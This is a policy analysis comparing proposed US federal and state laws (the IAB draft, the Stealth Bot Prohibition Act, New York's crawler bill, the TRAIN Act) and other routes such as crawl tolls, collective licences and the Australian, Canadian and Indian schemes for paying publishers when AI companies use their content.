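### The White House's position

On 20 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the IAB released its draft, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Its recommendations to Congress are not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

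In the parts on copyright that Giella quotes, the administration says it believes that training AI models on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but it accepts that others disagree and wants the courts to settle the question. It asks Congress not to do anything that would affect how judges decide whether training is fair use.

The IAB is asking Congress for nearly the opposite. Under its draft, OpenAI could win on fair use in the New York case and still owe publishers money for similar training in future. The IAB could reply that judges would still decide whether training infringes copyright, and that Congress would only be adding a separate claim. That is correct on the narrow reading of section 4(a), but it is unlikely to satisfy the White House. A ruling that training is fair use would help an AI company much less if it still needed every publisher's consent. Since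 March, the administration has also sided with the AI companies in a Justice Department filing in the New York case.

According to Crossan and colleagues, the framework also cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability. The IAB draft could be criticized for both, since it does not define terms such as "search bot" and sets no limit on damages.

The IAB and the White House disagree less over AI answers than over training. The White House says publishers and other creators should be protected from AI output that infringes their work, so a law limited to AI answers might be better received than one that also covered training. But the IAB wants more than the framework offers, because a summary can draw readers away from a publisher without infringing its copyright.

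The White House does suggest that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate payment with AI companies as a group "without incurring antitrust liability". Publishers compete with one another, so if they agreed on a price today, an AI company could sue them for price fixing. Protection from such lawsuits would help small blogs in particular, since few AI companies would bother to negotiate with each one.

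But the proposed system is voluntary. An AI company that expects to win on fair use could refuse to negotiate about training, and publishers would have no way to make it pay. The IAB draft would let them sue. The two proposals could work well together, but the White House supports only the voluntary system.

Congress can ignore the framework, but President Trump could veto a bill that does so. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would be very hard to get for a bill the technology industry opposed.

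### The bill publishers took to Congress

The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for more than 2,000 media brands, wrote the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, according to AdExchanger. Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis, both Florida Republicans, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9915 on 23 July 2026. It was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of September, when *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026) described the publishers' trip to Washington.

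That trip drew about twice as many executives as the one in 2025, Rijo reports. They included the chief executive of Condé Nast and the president of Hearst Magazines, who chairs the News/Media Alliance's board. Both companies are IAB members.

Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 18 November. The same day, 131 organisations sent them a letter of support, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026) reports that the organisations used the letter to ask other senators to co-sponsor the bill.

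It is unclear whether the IAB signed. *Bilirakis, Lee, and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), published in July by the Office of Rep. Gus Bilirakis, lists 13 supporters of the House bill. The IAB is not among them, but several of its largest publishing members are, including the New York Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and Hearst Magazines. Their support shows where they have put their lobbying effort, though it doesn't mean they oppose the IAB draft.

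Danielle Coffey, who runs the News/Media Alliance, explained the choice to AdExchanger by calling the bill "so reasonable and on its face unobjectionable" that it had the best chance publishers could get. It probably helps that the bill doesn't mention copyright or fair use, so members of Congress can vote for it without taking a position on the question the White House wants to leave to judges.

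The sponsors' speeches go further than their bill. In July, Bilirakis said it was wrong for AI bots to take news content and profit from it "without permission or compensation", but the House bill requires neither. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* describes the bill more accurately as a "first step" towards a working market for news content.

### What the House bill would ban

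The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a stealth bot as one that visits a site without first disclosing its identity and specific purpose, such as search indexing or AI training. Sending one would be illegal only if the visits were "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation. That is narrower than the description from Bilirakis's office, which says the bill would require web crawlers to identify themselves and disclose their purpose.

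The bill would separately ban anyone from intentionally passing a bot off as a person in order to use it with generative AI, even if the site isn't harmed.

An unidentified bot that fetched ten recipes for a purpose unrelated to AI would therefore probably be legal, as long as it didn't pose as a person on behalf of an AI company. An unidentified bot would break the law if it overloaded the cooking site's server.

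The difficult cases depend on the meaning of "commercial". If a hidden bot copies an article and an AI summary of it then draws readers away, the publisher loses business. A court could decide such a case either way, because the loss comes from the summary, while the ban concerns how the bot visits the site.

| | IAB draft | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft with no apparent sponsor | Introduced, with a Senate version |
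| Main duty | Get consent before using a bot to take content for AI | Don't burden a site with an undisclosed bot or disguise an AI bot as a person |
| Who enforces it | Publishers, in federal court | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general |
| Private lawsuits | Yes | No new right to sue |
| Penalty | Value of the content or lost profits, plus the AI company's profits, with triple damages in some cases | Up to $53,000 per violation, rising with inflation |
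| Payment to publishers | Through licences or court awards | None directly, though a state could seek compensation for its residents |
| Effect on other laws | Overrides section 107 and displaces state laws on ownership of intellectual property | None |

The House bill would require bots to be honest about their identity and purpose, but not to obey robots.txt. Suppose the cooking site's robots.txt forbids all bots, but an AI assistant's bot fetches the pizza page anyway, giving its real name and purpose. The AI company would owe nothing under the House bill, but could owe the site triple damages under the IAB draft if the page counts as covered content.

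Suppose an AI company hires a scraping service, which takes the page with a bot disguised as a human reader and passes it to the company. Under the IAB draft, the site could sue both the service and the AI company. Under the House bill, the FTC could seek a penalty from either, but the site would have to rely on the agency to act.

The House bill also wouldn't make Google use separate bots for search and AI answers. Google could probably comply by disclosing that Googlebot collects pages for both. The IAB draft would triple the damages Google owed if it used one bot for both without consent.

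### Would disclosure lead to payment?

The bill's supporters expect disclosure to indirectly help publishers get paid. A publisher that knows which company sent a bot, and why, can block it or offer the company a licence. Amelia Binder of Axel Springer called the bill a "first line of defense" and a step towards licensing deals.

This is plausible for the scraping services that TollBit identified, because they get past a site's defences by hiding who they are. If they had to identify themselves, more publishers could block them, and some of their customers might decide that a licence was the easiest way to get the articles.

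It would do much less about bots that already identify themselves, such as Googlebot, which few sites can block without hurting themselves. A site with many close substitutes would also gain little bargaining power from knowing the name of every bot.

The size of the penalty is uncertain because the bill doesn't define a "violation". If a disguised bot took the hypothetical site's 50,000 articles and each article counted as a violation, the maximum would be $2.65 billion. If the whole operation counted as one violation, the maximum would be $53,000, about half of the $100,000 that the site might win in restitution under the IAB draft. A judge could also set the penalty well below the maximum.

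Civil penalties go to the government. State attorneys general could seek damages or restitution for residents, which might include publishers based in the state. But they could not sue a company while the FTC or the US attorney general was suing it over the same violations. The government could bring cases that a small blog could never afford, but the blog couldn't force the government to sue.

Coffey told AdExchanger that many stealth bots come from Russia and China, and Conan Gallaty of the Tampa Bay Times thinks national security concerns could win the bill votes in both parties. An American regulator would struggle to collect a penalty from an operator in either country. But the bill also covers anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes someone else to send one, so an American AI company that hired a foreign scraping service could be liable. A company that only bought copies someone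 else had already made might not be liable under either the bill or the IAB draft.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) accept that aggressive bots can slow websites down or knock them offline. But they object that the Senate version would unmask bots in general, including those people use to search and archive the web.

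Anonymity has legitimate uses. A reporter checking whether an online shop charges more in some neighbourhoods may need a bot that looks like an ordinary customer, because the shop could show different prices to a bot that identified itself. Under the House text, a few such visits would probably be legal if the reporter used no generative AI. But if she had an AI model sort the results, she might break the rule against disguising a bot as a person. The bill has no exemption for journalism or research, though Congress could add one without weakening the bill much.

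### Bills on training

Another proposal, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners see an AI developer's training records to find out whether it had used their work. Senators from both parties, including Hawley, introduced it in 2025, and Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House version in January 2026. Supporters include the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Giella.

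The bill is about access to evidence, not payment. It would let a small site find out, without first going through a lawsuit like that of the *New York Times*, whether a developer had trained on its articles. The site could then use the answer in a copyright case, or in a claim under the IAB draft if that became law. The records might not be enough for a claim under the draft, though, because they might not show who sent the bot.

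The other proposal is the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House published its framework. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also introduced the TRAIN Act. The draft combines rules on children's safety, chatbots, copyright and political bias. Giella lists it among the proposals that would make companies liable for training AI on at least some copyrighted material.

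Blackburn's draft has not been introduced either, but as a senator she could introduce it herself. According to Alston & Bird (2026), it generally follows the White House's priorities but differs notably on copyright. Together with Hawley's work on S. 2367, this suggests that not every Republican senator follows the administration's view of training. The IAB could find allies in the Senate, although they would have to disagree openly with the White House.

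A broad package gives a copyright measure more potential supporters, but objections to other parts of the package can also defeat it. Duball reports in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that Blackburn's draft includes a version of the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed that act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it then stalled in the House over free speech concerns. The IAB draft, which would override fair use, would also face free speech objections and has far less support.

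### New York's bill

New York lawmakers moved much faster than Congress. They introduced the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 8 May 2026, and it passed the State Assembly four weeks later, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026). The bill would make companies disclose the bots they send to news organisations' sites. The state attorney general could seek up to $15,000 for each day of violations, or about $5.5 million for a full year.

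Michael Gianaris, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, made the same argument as Cohen. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) reports that his memo accuses technology companies of using hidden bots to "free ride off of the hard work of dedicated journalists" while drawing readers away from news sites.

That headline was premature, because the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. In June, Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted she was unlikely to act before the November election. It is unclear whether she has signed it since.

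New York's bill applies only to news sites, so it covers fewer sites than the House bill, but it may protect them better. It would forbid hidden bots from causing a news site "economic harm", and a complaint about lost readers fits that wording more easily than the House bill's.

It might also help publishers discover who is behind a bot. EFF and other civil society groups objected in a letter to Hochul that news organisations could use subpoenas to identify bot operators without first showing any misconduct or injury. That would be a major advantage for publishers, because scraping services leave so little trace in their records. The groups' concern is also reasonable, since a news company could use the same power against a researcher or a critic. Requiring some evidence of harm before a court issued a subpoena would address much of that concern.

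Stan reports that legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have proposed similar rules. The House text of the federal bill leaves state laws in place, although the News/Media Alliance presents the bill as a way to set one national standard. A company could follow the federal disclosure rule and still break a stricter one in New York. The White House, which wants fewer conflicting state rules on AI, might ask Congress to change the bill's treatment of state laws.

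### What happens in January 2027

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, the TRAIN Act and S. 2367 will expire if they haven't passed both chambers by the time the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members who still want them would then have to reintroduce them and send them through committee again.

Wicker and Luján introduced their bill less than seven weeks before the deadline. It could probably become law in time only if Congress attached it to a large bill that has to pass before the end of the year, as it sometimes does with small bills. More likely, they were preparing for 2027, since a bill with sponsors from both parties in both chambers is easier to revive than one that nobody has introduced.

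The IAB's proposal has not been introduced as a bill, so the end of the session does it little harm. A new session may even help, because if Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce S. 2367, the IAB could ask them to let companies sue as well as individuals. That change would give publishers a right to sue over AI training without needing a sponsor for a separate bill. It would also entitle them to S. 2367's minimum award of $1,000, which the IAB left out of its own draft.

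Few members have said publicly what they would do about publishers in the next Congress. Giella wrote an article on that subject and asked members about their plans, but quoted none of them on 2027. She thinks growing concern about AI might lead Congress to pass new copyright rules, though it might also keep leaving the matter to judges.

In its framework, the White House asks Congress to keep watching the courts and to consider whether creators need more protection. If Judge Stein rules that AI training is fair use, publishers could argue that they have waited for the courts, as the administration wanted, and now need a new law. The administration could reply that higher courts have yet to rule, and appeals could take years.

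## How else could publishers be paid?

Even without a new federal right to sue, publishers can charge bots for access, sell licences alone or in groups, or lobby for a law like those in Australia and Canada that make technology companies pay. The IAB's main argument for its draft is that small ad-funded sites will otherwise disappear, so the test for each alternative should be whether it would help keep such a site in business.

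### Charging bots for access

In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl, a system that lets publishers charge bots for access to their pages. When a bot requests a page, Cloudflare, whose network sits between the bot and the site, replies with a price. If the bot's operator agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the operator and passes the money to the publisher. Publishers choose which bots to charge, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025). According to PPC Land, a publisher sets one price for its whole site and can let particular bots in free or block them.

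RSL, the licence file that robots.txt can point to, states a publisher's terms but can't make anyone pay. Those terms can include a subscription or a fee for each AI answer that uses the content. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium, Quora and Ziff Davis were among the companies behind RSL's launch in September 2025, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Licensing Comparison* (2025).

A third system is the Content Monetization Protocol (CoMP) from IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's technical affiliate, which released version 1.0 for public comment on 10 March (IAB Tech Lab, 2026). The protocol gives publishers and marketplaces a standard way to tell AI systems what content they offer, and to make sure a commercial agreement exists before a bot crawls it. The two sides still have to negotiate the price themselves. Comments closed in April, and it is unclear whether the Tech Lab has since issued a final version.

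CoMP depends on publishers already being able to keep bots out. Hillary Slattery of the Tech Lab said in MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes Machine-Readable Tag Allowing LLMs To Crawl Content* that it "assumes the foundation already exists". A small blog that can't detect a disguised bot would gain little from CoMP.

### Payment per crawl or per answer

Suppose an AI assistant's bot crawls the pizza dough recipe ten times in a month, and the assistant uses the stored copy in 20,000 answers. The bot also crawls an old news story 500 times, but the assistant never uses it.

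| Page | Crawls | Answers | Income at 1 cent per crawl | Income at 0.1 cent per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza recipe | 10 | 20,000 | $0.10 | $20 |
| Old news story | 500 | 0 | $5 | $0 |

Payment per answer, which the industry calls "pay per query", rewards the pages people use. Katsur, who runs the Tech Lab, prefers it because it resembles how ads pay for each visit. "Pay per query scales. Pay per crawl does not," he says in AdExchanger's *Behind The IAB Tech Lab’s New Initiative To Deal With AI Scraping*.

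Cloudflare has come to a similar view. In July 2026, Conroy announced in *Making AI search smarter* that the company would start turning Pay Per Crawl into "Pay Per Use". He reported that more than half of the crawling by legitimate bots re-fetches pages that haven't changed. An AI company charged per crawl could therefore halve its bill by skipping those re-fetches, while still using publishers' work just as much.

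Payment per answer is hard for publishers to check. They can count crawls in their own traffic records, but only the AI company knows how many answers used a page. The Tech Lab wants AI companies to log each use so that publishers can send accurate invoices, which works only if the companies log honestly. Payment per answer also pays publishers nothing for training, since a model doesn't fetch a page when it uses what it learned in training.

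Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that Google's summaries remove about 23 clicks from every 100 searches that show one. If each click leads to one page view worth 1.5 cents, publishers lose about 35 cents per 100 summaries. To replace that income, Google would have to pay a fee of roughly a third of a cent per summary, shared among the sites that lost clicks.

Even if every bot paid, the hypothetical site would need a crawling toll of about 3.5 cents per visit to recover the roughly $1,125 it loses to Google's summaries. At TollBit's ratio of one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits, the site's million page views would come with about 32,000 bot visits, so a one-cent toll would bring in about $320.

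### Which AI companies take part?

Cloudflare named two small search companies as partners for its Pay Per Use trials. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. PPC Land reports that neither arrangement came with a published price. Conroy called the project an experiment and did not say how much publishers had earned from Pay Per Crawl in its first year.

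The largest AI developers have shown less interest. Google and Meta attended a Tech Lab workshop in 2025, but Katsur told AdExchanger that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity wouldn't return Tech Lab's calls. Plagiarism Today named no leading AI developer among RSL's backers.

Tolls have therefore probably done very little for small sites so far. They could eventually suit them well, because a blog can switch on a toll without hiring a lawyer. But the evidence of harm is strongest for Google's summaries, and few sites would risk charging the bot that lists them in Google's search results.

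### Blocking and login walls

Publishers that can't get paid can still try to keep bots out. Eight in ten of the top news sites in the US and UK block at least one AI training bot, according to The Current's *The battle between news publishers and AI bots is heating up*. The magazine publisher People Inc. started blocking some bots by default on some of its sites, and the number it blocked rose by 600%.

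Blocking is less useful against companies that combine search and AI. In July 2026 Cloudflare planned to block Googlebot by default on sites that refused AI training, but it dropped the plan in September, Rijo reports. Almost no site owners were willing to give up search traffic. Stopping disguised bots is possible but expensive, and TollBit's chief executive told The Current that costs rise as a publisher blocks more.

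Some of the harm also falls on readers. The *Guardian* and the *New York Times* have begun restricting access to their sites by the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, because they worry that AI companies will get their articles from it. A reader who wants to check whether a newspaper quietly changed a story may then have no earlier copy to compare.

A login wall, which makes people register before they can read, stops more bots but also turns away casual readers. AI summaries cost the hypothetical site about 7.5% of its income. If a login wall drove away more than 7.5% of its readers, the site would be worse off even if the wall won back every click lost to the summaries. A local newspaper with loyal readers might stay below that limit, and could earn more from ads once it knew who those readers were, but a recipe site that depends on strangers arriving from Google would probably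 lose too many.

### Licences, alone and in groups

Large publishers have earned far more from licences than anyone has reported from tolls. In most deals, an AI company pays a publisher a negotiated fee. Meta's reported deal with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year. Meta's other AI licensing partners include Reuters, *Fox News* and *Le Monde*, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). Small sites rarely get such offers, partly because negotiating with each one costs too much.

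Suppose an AI company is willing to pay 10,000 small sites $1,000 a year each, or $10 million in total. If the legal work for each contract costs $2,000, the company would spend twice as much on lawyers as on content in the first year. A single contract with a group representing all 10,000 sites would remove most of the legal cost.

Publishers could also be paid through marketplaces or collective licences. In a marketplace, publishers post standard terms and AI developers choose what to buy. Microsoft opened one in 2026 that ties payment to use. A collective licence covers many publishers at once, and the organisation that sells it divides the money among them. RSL's founders set up a non-profit, the RSL Collective, for this purpose, according to MediaPost. The News/Media Alliance has negotiated licences that its members can choose to join, including one in 2025 with ProRata, an AI search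 start-up that shares revenue with publishers.

Collective licences and marketplaces are open to more publishers than individual deals are, but they need buyers. Yahoo's purchase of a collective licence in November 2026 is encouraging, though it was that licence's first sale. A marketplace also doesn't guarantee a small site any income, because AI companies can choose to buy only from its best-known publishers.

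Antitrust law limits how far publishers can cooperate on price, but collective licensing has some protection. Songwriters have long sold joint licences through groups such as BMI. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to treat those licences as automatically illegal, partly because it was impractical for buyers to negotiate separately with thousands of songwriters. Buyers could still approach individual songwriters directly.

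A publishers' group that left its members free to make their own deals could use the same defence. That defence would be much weaker if the members all agreed to block an AI company until it paid, because a court could treat that as an illegal boycott. Yet a joint refusal is the strongest threat that sites with many close substitutes could make.

Publishers can still apply pressure together in other ways. In October 2026 they sent Meta a joint letter objecting to new commercial terms that affected how it could use their content (News/Media Alliance, *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta Demanding It Withdraw New Harmful Terms*, 2026). Meta then delayed the terms by a month, according to Guaglione's *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (2026). The delay was a small concession, and the letter didn't include a request for a common price, which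 would have been legally riskier.

Congress could remove the antitrust risk of publishers bargaining jointly, as the White House has suggested. An earlier bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have let news publishers bargain jointly with Google and Facebook, but Congress never passed it.

### Australia's levy

Australia's first news bargaining law, passed in 2021, let the government send a platform to arbitration if it wouldn't agree on a price with publishers. The government never used that power, because Google and Meta signed deals to avoid it. Rod Sims, who ran the competition regulator at the time, put those deals at more than A$200 million a year. But Meta realised it could avoid paying by not carrying news, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*.

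A new law, the News Bargaining Incentive, closed that loophole on 20 August 2026. It places a 2.5% levy on the Australian advertising revenue of large search and social media companies, whether or not they carry news. They can reduce the levy to zero by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher takes $1.50 off the levy, and each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one takes off $2. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy.

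A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would therefore owe A$25 million. It could cancel the levy by spending less than that on deals with publishers, about A$16.7 million if they are large or A$12.5 million if they are smaller. The government sets the total, while platforms and publishers negotiate individual prices.

The law does more for small news publishers than most of the alternatives. Besides the larger discount, it gives regional and small publishers a 20% higher weighting when the government distributes levy money, and offers grants to publishers with annual revenue below A$150,000, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). However, if a platform makes eight deals and cancels its levy, other publishers get no levy money from it. Country Press Australia alone represents about 240 local and regional titles, whose best chance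 of being paid is probably a joint deal. Australia's competition regulator has let the group's members bargain together since 2021.

The law is also poorly suited to AI. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the law doesn't cover AI platforms, so OpenAI and Anthropic owe nothing. Google and Meta owe the same amount no matter how much news their AI products use. Publishers that don't produce news, such as cooking sites, get no help.

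Meta objects that the levy has "no credible connection to news", according to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026). That criticism is fair if the levy is meant to pay for content, but any closer connection would let Meta once again avoid paying by dropping news. The White House called an early version of the scheme "foreign extortion", so it would be unlikely to support an American version.

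### Canada's payments and Meta's withdrawal

Canada's Online News Act became law in 2023 and required Google and Meta to pay for news on their platforms. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram instead. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, to be exempt from bargaining with publishers individually. *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* (Legree, 2026) reports that Google paid C$102.5 million in 2026, the second year of payments.

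A non-profit, the Canadian Journalism Collective, divides the money according to how many full-time staff each organisation employs to produce original news. In 2025, 445 organisations received an average of about C$225,000 each. The newspaper chain Postmedia received C$10.3 million in 2026, and together with Bell Media, Corus and the *Globe and Mail* took about 29% of the total. Hill Times Publishing, a smaller publisher that owns the site that published Legree's report, received C$409,474.

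Canada's system is much easier for a small newsroom to use than a lawsuit, but it excludes many small sites, such as recipe blogs. Publishers can't count freelancers toward their payments, so a local news site that relies on freelancers may get little. The payments haven't ended local closures. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a union's letter to Canada's culture minister, reports that 142 local outlets closed in five years, although most of that period came before Google's first payment.

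If payment depends on whether a company uses news, the company can avoid paying by dropping news, as Meta did in Canada. Canadian publishers got no money from Meta and lost their readers on Facebook and Instagram. In November 2026, *Politico* reported that the Canadian government had come close to exempting Meta during trade talks with the United States. The culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss it, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*.

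Under the rumoured deal, Meta would restore news without paying for it and seek AI licences from publishers it chose. MediaPolicy.ca, a blog on Canadian media policy, argues that this would return publishers to the days when Meta picked favourites and largely dictated the price. If the rumour is accurate, that seems right, and small publishers would be the least likely to benefit.

Another problem is that the law deals with links, while Google increasingly answers searches with AI. A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the law for AI. Google's agreement expires in 2029. Meanwhile, the government is spending more public money. Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that Canada's latest budget largely abandons the effort to make platforms pay and replaces it with about C$1.5 billion for culture and news.

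### India's proposed licence

In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory licence that would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, as long as they paid royalties. Publishers couldn't refuse to license their work. A government-appointed body would set the rates as a share of AI revenue, and a central organisation would collect and distribute the money.

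A small site would collect its share without suing or negotiating, but that share could be tiny. If a developer earned $1 billion from a model trained on five billion pages and paid a 1% royalty, each page would earn a fifth of a cent. A blog with 2,000 articles would get $4, and the hypothetical site with 50,000 articles would get $100. Both would need royalties from many developers, or a much higher rate, to earn a meaningful amount.

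The proposal has not produced any payments so far. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but it still wasn't ready in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

A court ruling has also made the idea less urgent for AI companies. On 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI while their lawsuit continues. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court provisionally found that Indian copyright law allows training on the articles. Justice Amit Bansal also wrote that training would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources. That objection applies less to the committee's plan than to the IAB draft, because the plan would replace those licences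 with one.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Who sets the price | Who misses out | Paid by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAB draft | The two sides, or a court | Sites that can't afford to sue | Nothing |
| Tolls | Usually the publisher | Sites that can't stop bots from avoiding the toll | Apparently little |
| Voluntary licences | The two sides, or a collective | Most small sites | Large sums, mainly to large publishers |
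| Australia | The government sets the levy, and the two sides negotiate deals | Sites that don't publish news | More than A$200 million a year at one point under the old law; too early to tell under the new one |
| Canada | Google and the government | Sites with no employed journalists | C$202.5 million from Google |
| India | A government-appointed body | Nobody in principle, but shares could be tiny | Nothing |

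Canada's scheme has the best record of getting money to small newsrooms. But none of these routes has yet provided meaningful income to the kind of site Cohen described, a small blog that depends on ad revenue and may not cover news.

### Would a right to sue make the other routes work?

Publishers argue that AI companies won't pay tolls or buy licences while they can scrape for free. Katsur told AdExchanger that government support was as essential to the Tech Lab's project as the cooperation of AI companies. The IAB draft would provide that support, since a company that ignored the price in a publisher's RSL file would risk a lawsuit.

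This argument is convincing for publishers with something distinctive to sell, such as the only newspaper covering a town council. If scraping became risky, AI companies would often find it cheapest to pay a modest automatic fee. Liability would also encourage them to buy collective licences, since one contract would protect them from thousands of possible claims.

AI companies would have good reason to stop using sites that have many close substitutes. Suppose a blog's recipes are worth $20 a year to an AI company. If the company has to spend $50 checking who owns them and what terms apply, it will drop the blog. An automatic system that cut this cost to $1 would solve that problem, but the blog would still be competing with sites that let AI companies use their recipes free in return for a link, so the price it could charge would probably fall close to zero.

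The blog wouldn't lose many visits if it were dropped from AI answers, because they send so few readers. But like opting out of Google's summaries alone, being dropped probably wouldn't bring readers back.

Canada's experience suggests that companies will drop news if the law lets them. AI companies are less likely to give up news entirely than Meta was, because they need current information to answer questions. They are much more likely to license a few hundred large publishers and ignore the rest. The IAB draft would allow this, because a company that doesn't use a site's content owes that site nothing.

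A right to sue would make voluntary payment work better for many publishers, but probably not for most of the small sites the IAB says it wants to save. Those sites would have a better chance of being paid under a collective licence that covered every site unless its owner opted out, because AI companies couldn't then buy access only to the biggest publishers. Congress would have to create such a system, because a voluntary group can't license the work of publishers who never joined it.
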